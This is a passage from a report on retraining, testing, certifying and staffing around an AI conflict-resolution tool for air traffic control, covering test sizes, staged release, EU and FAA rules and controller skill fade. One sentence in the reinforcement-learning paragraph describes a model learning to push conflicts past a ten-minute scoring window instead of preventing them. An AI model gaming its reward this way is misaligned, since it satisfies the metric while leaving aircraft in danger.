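Real outcomes make the best labels for predictions. If the model predicted that a jet would be at 33,000 feet after five minutes and the radar shows 32,400, the error is 600 feet, whatever the controller thought of the advice. As with measuring drift, this works only for flights whose instructions didn't change in the meantime. To label recommendations, engineers can use the radar tracks to project what would have happened without the controller's later corrections. In the second-conflict case, the projected separation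 is 2.6 miles, so the correct label is "unsafe".

A developer can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions in a simulator and receives a score for each result, so nobody has to label individual cases. Someone still has to design the score. If it penalises only conflicts in the next ten minutes, the model may learn to delay conflicts beyond that period rather than prevent them.

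### How many cases a test needs

The earlier rule of thumb for test sizes comes from a short calculation. If a model gives an unsafe output in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If engineers find no unsafe outputs in n cases, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p when that chance is 5% or less. For small p, this requires about 3 ÷ p cases.

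| To support a rate below | Cases needed with no unsafe output | Cases needed if one is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 470,000 |

The hypothetical tool would take 150 days to produce 300,000 recommendations, and experts spending 30 seconds on each would need 2,500 hours to judge them. A provider that needs such a low error rate will have to let software do most of the judging, or rely on a separate checker so that the model itself can have a higher error rate.

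The rule also assumes that the developer gets only one attempt. A version whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 cases. If the developer tests ten such versions, each on 3,000 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same cases doesn't solve the problem, because the developer learns from each failure what to correct for that particular test. The safety engineer should therefore limit the number of attempts, record all of them and keep some cases for a final test.

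Gaube and colleagues write that changes to air traffic control systems often need simulation testing "for several weeks without an incident" before they enter service. Four weeks at the invented tool's normal volume would produce 56,000 recommendations, far more than 3,000. If someone had judged every recommendation to be safe and the cases were independent, this would support a rate of unsafe recommendations below about 1 in 19,000.

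But incidents are much rarer than unsafe recommendations. If 1 in 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, the four weeks would include 56 unsafe ones, and controllers who catch 70% of them would miss about 17. If 1 in 30 of those led to an incident, there would be a 57% chance of no incidents. A version that made unsafe recommendations twice as often would still pass about a third of the time.

The 56,000 cases are not independent either. If they come in groups of about 20 that share the same weather and traffic, and the tool tends to be right or wrong on a whole group, they provide roughly as much evidence as 2,800 independent cases. Four weeks of summer traffic would also include few of the strong headwinds that the retraining was meant to address. Weeks of simulation are good for finding software crashes, awkward displays and gross errors. To measure a low rate of unsafe advice, the engineer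 needs to choose the conditions, count the cases and judge the outputs directly.

### Running the new version and releasing it

After those tests, the new version runs on live data beside the old one, but controllers don't see its outputs. Engineers compare the two. If the versions give the same advice in 1,900 of a day's 2,000 cases, reviewers can concentrate on the other 100, which include nearly everything the retraining changed. They should also check a sample of the 1,900, because the versions may share a fault.

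This trial can't show how controllers will respond to the new version's advice. It also can't show how the new version performs after aircraft make the turns it recommends, because the aircraft fly according to the old version's recommendations and the controllers' own decisions. The provider can test both in a simulator, including how many of the new version's errors controllers catch.

Controllers who have worked with the old version have learned where it tends to fail, and some of that knowledge will now be wrong. The briefing should describe what they will see, for example "In strong headwinds the tool will suggest descents more often than turns." Being told that accuracy has improved by 12% doesn't help them know what to look out for. Supervisors and controllers in neighbouring sectors need the same briefing, particularly if the new version will change the levels at which traffic enters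 those sectors.

The provider can then release the new version in one sector and limit traffic there to what controllers can handle without the tool. If that sector gets 100 recommendations a day, a fault that makes 1 in 50 unsafe has a 98% chance of producing at least one unsafe recommendation within two days. A fault that makes 1 in 1,000 unsafe has a 25% chance of producing no unsafe recommendations in two weeks. Staged release limits the harm from a serious fault but can't replace testing for rare ones.

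The old version has to stay ready throughout. Engineers should practise switching back to it, because it may no longer accept the current data format or may lack a recent airspace change. Switching back also restores the old version's known weakness, so the supervisor has to reinstate the earlier restrictions, such as the 7-mile limit in strong headwinds. The provider should state in advance which results would trigger switching back and who may order it, so that a supervisor at night doesn't have to find the project manager.

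### Who approves the change

Under Regulation 2017/373, a retrained model is a change to the provider's operational system, even if the screen looks the same. Before a supplier's new model can go into service, the provider has to assess it and notify the national authority, as it did for the original tool. The authority decides whether to review the change based on how severe the consequences could be and how complex or unfamiliar the safety argument is. If it reviews the change, the provider must wait for approval.

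The model may also fall under the EU's rules for ground equipment. Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 requires EASA to certify equipment that supports controllers in separating aircraft, and any change to the design of such equipment requires further checks. EASA lists that regulation and its companion, 2023/1769, in its rulemaking plan for AI.

None of these rules yet specifies how much new evidence a retrained model needs. Halldale reports that EASA's 2025 proposal would vary the evidence with an AI system's authority and its effect on safety, which EASA contrasts with treating AI as "a simple software update". The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses in September.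 Until the rules are final, a provider and its authority have to agree on the evidence case by case. It would help to do this before the first retraining, perhaps by listing which small changes need only a standard set of tests and which larger ones reopen the full assessment.

In the United States, the FAA's Air Traffic Organization must assess the safety risk of a change before making it. Its own managers accept the remaining risk, but the FAA's safety oversight office must approve the controls for any hazard initially rated high-risk. The Department of Transportation's AI policy also covers retraining, but in effect leaves approval with the FAA. At Guam, an FAA regional office approved the altered software, and FAA evaluators twice failed to have it corrected. An American provider therefore has particular reason to have someone outside the project examine each new version.

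### Frozen models and models that keep learning

All these steps assume that the model stays frozen between releases, so the version in the control room is the one engineers tested. A continually learning model adjusts its weights in service, perhaps every night. The best argument for allowing this is that the model could adapt to a new aircraft type within days, while the next release of a frozen model might be months away.

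Each update puts the earlier safety evidence out of date. If the invented tool learned every night, each version would make only 2,000 recommendations before being replaced. Even if someone judged all 2,000 and found them safe, this would support a claim of no better than about one unsafe recommendation in 670, and only for a version that had already been replaced. Copies at different centres would also come to differ, and an investigator would have to recover the exact weights from the day of an incident before replaying it.

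A model that learns every night would also have to use the labels available by then, mostly controllers' responses, and no panel could review them in time. Errors that controllers accept would therefore enter the model within a day, before a developer had a chance to notice them.

EASA's 2025 proposal would initially rule out learning in service for safety-related AI, and the FAA's 2024 roadmap treats frozen and learning models separately. The EU's AI Act is more permissive. Under Article 43, changes that a developer specified in advance, as part of the original assessment, don't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Article 43 doesn't apply directly to air traffic control, but EASA's proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. In that section, Article 15 requires reducing the risk that a learning system's biased outputs become inputs to its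 later operation.

A provider can get much of the benefit of continual learning by retraining the model on a fixed schedule, for example every three months, and testing each version before release. For changes that can't wait for the next version, it can let the developer update a few values, such as the average climb rate of a new aircraft type, and have a conventional program reject any value outside set limits. Before launch, engineers can test the tool at both ends of each allowed range and at points in between, which they can't do for every set of weights that a model might learn.

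## Training each role and keeping its skills

Controllers can learn from a briefing what a new version does differently, but they need training to recognise the tool's errors and to run a busy sector after it stops. Using the tool also takes away much of the daily practice that would keep these skills fresh. Engineers and developers need training too, because each knows only part of what oversight requires.

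### What each role must be able to do

The teaching and testing methods in the table are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| Role | Must be able to | How to teach it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Name the tool's limits, recognise its typical errors and work without it | Replays of real errors; simulator sessions in which the tool fails | A mix of safe and unsafe recommendations; a failure at peak traffic |
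| Supervisor | Tell a shared fault from a coincidence and withdraw the tool safely | Exercises with engineers and the traffic flow manager | A simulated shift with scattered error reports |
| System engineer | Notice bad output from a program that is running normally | Practice with the tool's data feeds and logs | A working system that receives yesterday's wind |
| Safety engineer | Judge whether test results support the claimed error rate | Past test reports, explained by someone who ran the tests | A report with planted flaws |
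| AI developer | Explain separation, local practice and the effects of workload | Days beside controllers; turns at a simulator | Rejected recommendations, to be explained |
| Compliance officer | Judge whether records prove what managers claim | Audits alongside a safety engineer | A set of records with gaps |

IFATCA says controllers currently receive no formal training in AI or machine learning. It also says they don't want programming lessons, and it asks whether they need to know how developers choose a model's settings. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that pilots couldn't follow an AI assistant's calculations, however much theory they learned, unless the assistant explained them. The same is true of controllers, so most of their training should cover what the tool gets wrong.

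Some theory still helps controllers. IFATCA points out that they learn the principles of radar, so they know that an aircraft can vanish from the screen when it flies directly over the antenna. The equivalent for a learned model might be knowing that the developer trained it mostly on summer traffic, so its speed predictions are doubtful in winter winds. A controller can use that fact without knowing any statistics.

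Suppose an instructor shows two controllers 30 recorded recommendations, 6 of them unsafe. The first rejects all 6 but also 12 of the 24 safe ones. The second rejects 4 of the unsafe ones and 1 safe one. The first controller caught more errors, but the second made more correct decisions overall, 27 to 18. The instructor should report the two kinds of mistake separately, because the first controller needs to learn when the tool is right and the second needs to learn where it fails. The test measures how well they recognise errors, but not how alert they stay over months.

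To assess how well a controller works without the tool, an assessor can use behaviours that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United nations agency for aviation, already lists for controllers. They include detecting that a system has degraded, assessing the effect, following the procedure, and finding a solution when no procedure exists, as quoted by the controllers' federation IFATCA. In the simulator, the tool should sometimes fail without an alarm, because a controller who always gets a warning never practises detecting the failure.

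Supervisors need a different exercise. Over 20 minutes, an instructor could send them four error reports, three with a shared cause and one unrelated, while a sector fills up. The exercise tests whether they notice the pattern, call the engineer, and reduce traffic in time. Anyone who may have to stand in for a supervisor, as the lone controller at Zurich did, needs the same training.

Trainers could test a safety engineer by providing a supplier's report of 3,000 cases with no unsafe output. The engineer should ask how many earlier versions failed, whether any of the test days were also used to train the system, and how many cases came from storms. Engineers who can't ask these questions will tend to accept the supplier's conclusion.

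Developers usually know the model but have never handled traffic. A developer might add a useful warning that appears as soon as the tool finds a conflict, without realising that the controller may be listening to a readback and have to choose which to attend to. The developer would see this problem after sitting with a controller for a few hours. To test what developers have learned, the provider could ask them to explain why controllers rejected 20 of the tool's recommendations, then compare their answers with the controllers' reasons.

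*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey of 231 aviation professionals that closed in January 2024. Asked what a controller would need for working with an AI partner, respondents rated general AI knowledge 5.53 out of 7 on average, data literacy 5.52, and cognitive skills such as attention and reasoning 5.47. These scores are too close to rank. Respondents also suggested other competencies, including dealing with boredom and identifying when an AI decision needs checking. The second is the most useful suggestion because a syllabus can be built around it. One respondent thought that a good AI system should require few new competencies.

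### What the rules require

Regulation (EU) 2015/340 requires a controller to hold a licence with a unit endorsement for the sectors or aerodrome where she works. An endorsement lasts up to three years. To renew it, she must have worked a minimum number of hours, completed refresher training and passed an assessment. Refresher training must cover abnormal and emergency situations. The provider sets the details of these requirements in a unit competence scheme, which the national authority approves. When a provider changes the working environment, for example by adding an AI tool, it must give conversion training if its safety assessment shows a need.

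Under the regulation, a controller may go no more than 90 days without using her endorsement. This limit doesn't cover time away from manual work, so a controller who works every week with a resolution tool switched on can meet it without having solved a conflict unaided for years. The provider can close this gap itself by adding a minimum number of hours without the tool to its competence scheme.

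For system engineers, Regulation 2017/373 sets out basic training, qualification training, training on the particular systems they maintain, and continuing training. The engineers don't need an EU licence, but providers must assess their competence. Training on an AI tool fits most naturally into the training on particular systems, where engineers can learn the tool's feeds and logs. Safety engineers have no comparable syllabus and are covered by the general duty to employ competent staff.

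In the United States, FAA Order JO 3120.4 governs controllers' technical training. Controllers qualify on positions at their own facility, take refresher training and receive supplemental training when equipment or procedures change. FAA technicians must be authorized on a particular system before they may certify it as fit for service. As in Europe, these rules can cover an AI tool as new equipment, but they don't list what anyone should know about a learned model.

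EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is not binding, but it goes further. It asks applicants to identify the new competencies that users need, assess the risk that users will lose skills, and reduce that risk through training. The organisation should also adapt its syllabus and give awareness training to everyone involved, including top managers. Instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors need this training too. Examiners, for example, can't test a controller's knowledge of how the tool fails unless they have that knowledge themselves.

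EASA also wants organisations that operate AI tools to ensure that licences and certificates take account of AI. A provider can't do that alone, because legislators write the licensing rules and authorities issue the licences. But it can change its own training plan and competence scheme, which is probably the quickest option until the EU amends the regulation.

Neither Regulation 2015/340 nor Regulation 2017/373 sets a training syllabus for developers at an outside supplier. A developer can therefore build a tool that proposes turns to controllers without having learned the separation minima. The provider can require that knowledge in the contract, for instance by having each developer who works on the model spend three days a year in the control room. It should negotiate this before signing, while the supplier still has a reason to agree.

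### What is known about skill loss

Losing the traffic picture is easily confused with losing skill. The experiments on failed automation suggest that a controller can lose the picture within minutes if software does the searching. Skill loss takes longer, and even after she has found out where every aircraft is, she is slower or less certain in working out what to do. The student experiment was too short to measure skill loss.

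IFATCA treats skill fade as a danger and wants controllers to take a refresher course at least once a year. EASA asks for an assessment of the risk. Neither gives measurements of how quickly skills fade or a tested interval for practice, so a yearly course is a policy choice and may be too infrequent for a skill that controllers no longer use.

EASA's survey of what aviation professionals expect includes eight imagined cases, one of them set in 2035. In that case, an AI system resolves all conflicts and talks to the pilots, while a controller supervises it and practises in a simulator every three months. She has to intervene about once a year, never for anything serious, until a cyberattack stops the system in heavy daytime traffic.

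This case received the lowest overall score of the eight, 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 7. That is below the midpoint of 4, so the average answer was negative, although Berlenga describes it as basically in the middle of the scale. Respondents' comfort with their current skills for handling the case manually averaged 3.52, with 53% uncomfortable and 32% comfortable, and 49% did not accept that they were ready to perform without the system.

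The scores are weak evidence of skill loss among controllers. The survey was open to anyone in aviation with a connection to AI, and the published profile doesn't say how many respondents were controllers. Some scores may come from people who have never controlled traffic, such as aircraft engineers. The survey also didn't test anyone's skills. It is better evidence that people in the industry don't expect quarterly simulator practice to be enough.

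The respondents' comments support that reading. Berlenga sorted the reasons for rejecting the case into 272 items, of which 103 concerned competence. Regular manual practice was the most common single request, with 30 mentions. Suggestions for how much ranged from twice a year to every week, and one was to spend half of all working time on manual control.

The same respondents were more favourable to a case in which an AI executive controller works with a human planner. About 58% would accept such a partner and 20% would not. The questions differ too much to compare directly, but the gap suggests that people object less to AI in the control room than to depending on skills they no longer use. Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one of the eight cases, though the survey's summary gives this share as two-thirds.

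IFATCA also says that some skills may become obsolete, as happened when radar arrived, but admits they are hard to identify. A fair test is whether controllers still need the skill when the tool stops. If they must then resolve conflicts themselves, the provider can't treat conflict resolution as obsolete, even if the tool rarely stops.

### Finding the right interval

A provider can measure how quickly its own controllers lose skills. Suppose it tests 45 controllers in a simulator without the tool: 15 of them one month after their last practice, 15 after three months and 15 after six. On average, the groups can safely handle 40, 38 and 34 flights an hour. The groups should have had similar results before the tool arrived; otherwise, the differences may reflect who was in each group.

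In the earlier example, a sector that takes 50 flights an hour with the tool is two aircraft over its unaided limit when the tool stops. If six months without practice has reduced that limit from 40 flights an hour to 34, the sector is about three aircraft over.

IFATCA says that if a provider doesn't supply the training and controllers' skills decline, it should reduce traffic to match the lower skill level when the system fails. The principle is right, but the aircraft are already in the sector by then. The provider has to apply the lower traffic limit beforehand, when it decides how many flights the sector may take with the tool on.

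### What practice costs a short-staffed centre

Suppose a centre has 100 controllers who each work 1,200 hours a year at a position. They practise without the tool in four-hour simulator sessions, in pairs, with another controller as instructor. The figures are invented and leave out the people who play the pilots.

| Practice | Trainees' hours a year | Instructors' hours a year | Equivalent in full-time controllers |
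|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 800 | 400 | 1 |
| Every three months | 1,600 | 800 | 2 |
| Every month | 4,800 | 2,400 | 6 |
| Every week, for 44 weeks | 17,600 | 8,800 | 22 |

If the centre needs 105 controllers, it is already 6,000 hours short each year, which means 60 hours of overtime per person. Quarterly practice would raise that to 84 hours and occupy one simulator for 100 eight-hour days. A manager under pressure will be tempted to cancel the practice sessions first, because the effects of skipping them don't show until the tool fails, whereas being short a controller closes a sector that same day.

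Whether the practice is worth the time depends on how much traffic the tool adds. Spending 2% of controllers' hours on it is reasonable if the tool lets a sector take 25% more traffic, DLR's best figure for DIRC, but uses up most of the gain if the real increase is 3%. A business case that counts the extra flights but leaves out the training will overstate the benefit of any tool.

Live practice requires less extra staffing than simulator practice because the controller stays on the roster. She could work one quiet hour a week with the tool off, in traffic below the sector's unaided limit, which would give her 44 hours of practice a year. But an hour with 20 flights doesn't prepare her to take over a sector with 50. A reasonable programme for this centre would combine weekly live practice with two simulator sessions a year that cover failures at peak traffic, and would require the equivalent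 of about one extra controller. The provider should then test whether the programme keeps the unaided limit at 40.

IFATCA wants refresher courses to have no bearing on a controller's right to work, which makes it easier for controllers to admit a weakness and work on it. But a provider that relies on its controllers as the fallback also needs to know whether they can do the job. It can keep practice sessions free of consequences and leave the pass or fail decision to the assessment that the licence already requires.

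### Controllers with technical training

Gaube and colleagues suggest that some of the people who oversee a tool's behaviour over time could be controllers with technical training, who know the work and have the skills to make changes. These controllers could test new versions, turn colleagues' complaints into specifications and represent operations when developers design a feature.

The main benefit of a permanent post is that a controller could object to a bad idea early in the design and would still be there a year later when the first drift report arrived. IFATCA complains that controllers often join a project only at simulation or validation, when the important choices have already been made. It wants them to help decide whether a tool is needed at all, then to set requirements, define the training and take part in the risk assessment.

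Letting her change the model is harder to justify. Any change needs the same tests and approval whoever makes it, and a tester who also edits the model is checking her own work. It would be better for her to write the test cases and leave the changes to the developer.

Two half-time posts at the invented centre would take 1,200 hours a year, as many as one full-time controller works. A ten-week course for both would add about 550 hours in the first year. Half-time posts are better than full-time ones because the holders keep their endorsements and continue to see how colleagues use the tool. But two people can't represent 100. The two will probably be those who like technology most, and after helping to build a tool they may be slow to recommend switching it off. Fixed terms of two or three years would help, as would a rule that they don't approve releases.

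A centre that can't spare a working controller could offer the post to one who has recently retired or lost their medical certificate. This takes no one off the roster, but the person's knowledge of the sector will go out of date. Another option is to pair a controller with an engineer for one day a week. This takes less training, but the project then depends on both being free on the same day.

Real projects have mostly borrowed controllers for short periods, as the Victor5 trial and the CODA workshop did. Project Bluebird comes closer to the proposal because expert instructors judge its AI agents against a curriculum for trainee controllers. This brings operational knowledge into the test, but assessing how an agent controls traffic is narrower than following a tool from design into service. The controllers' union says the FAA did not involve it in SMART at all. None of these cases shows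 whether a permanent hybrid post reduces errors, so a provider that creates one should record which faults its holder finds that others missed.

### When the tool supplies the local knowledge

Most training for AI tools assumes that the controller already knows her sector, but researchers at DLR are studying tools that could change this. Meier, Finke and colleagues explain in *Flexible Air Traffic Controller Deployment with Artificial Intelligence Based Decision Support* that a controller needs a separate endorsement for each additional sector or aerodrome, and that the training can take several months. A centre may therefore keep a sector closed even though it has a spare controller elsewhere.

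The European project IFAV3 began in 2023 and looks for ways to let controllers hold more endorsements, or endorsements that cover a larger area. One part covers upper airspace and another covers remote tower centres, where controllers manage several airports through cameras and screens. The project sorts its support tools into seven categories. Some help controllers learn before, during or after a shift. Others supply information, recommend how to handle a flight or carry out routine tasks automatically. The last category covers all other tools, including those for supervisors.

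Learning tools and advisory tools have very different effects on a controller's competence. Suppose an experienced controller is new to a sector where a military area closes part of the airspace on weekday mornings. A learning tool that quizzes her about the area before her shift gives her knowledge she can still use if the tool fails. An advisory tool that steers every flight around the area lets her start work sooner, but she may never learn that the area exists. If she hasn't, and the tool fails while the area is closed, she can't safely run the sector without help, even in light traffic.

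There is still little evidence that AI can shorten the training. Meier and colleagues found 294 papers on AI decision support for controllers published between 2020 and 2024, and kept 52 after checking their relevance and quality. Much of the work concerned upper airspace, and they found no research that directly addressed towers or remote tower centres. *Using flexible controller validation methods to advance the endorsement practices* (2025) reports a survey of 38 European controllers on using flexible endorsements in remote tower centres. The controllers raised some safety concerns. Their opinions and expectations can guide the design but can't show that a controller with less local training performs as well.

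More endorsements also mean less practice in each sector. A controller who spends her 1,200 hours in one sector works there about 27 hours a week over 44 weeks. If she splits them evenly among four, she gets less than 7 hours a week in each. The tool may make up for the lost familiarity while it works, but when it fails, she must work unaided in a sector where she has had a quarter of the practice.

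A provider could treat an endorsement that depends on a tool as limited. It could require at least one controller with full local training in each group of sectors on every shift, and test the others with the tool switched off before deciding how much traffic they may handle. That would give up some of the flexibility, since the roster would still depend on a few fully trained people. Without them, a software failure could leave only controllers who are licensed but don't know the airspace.
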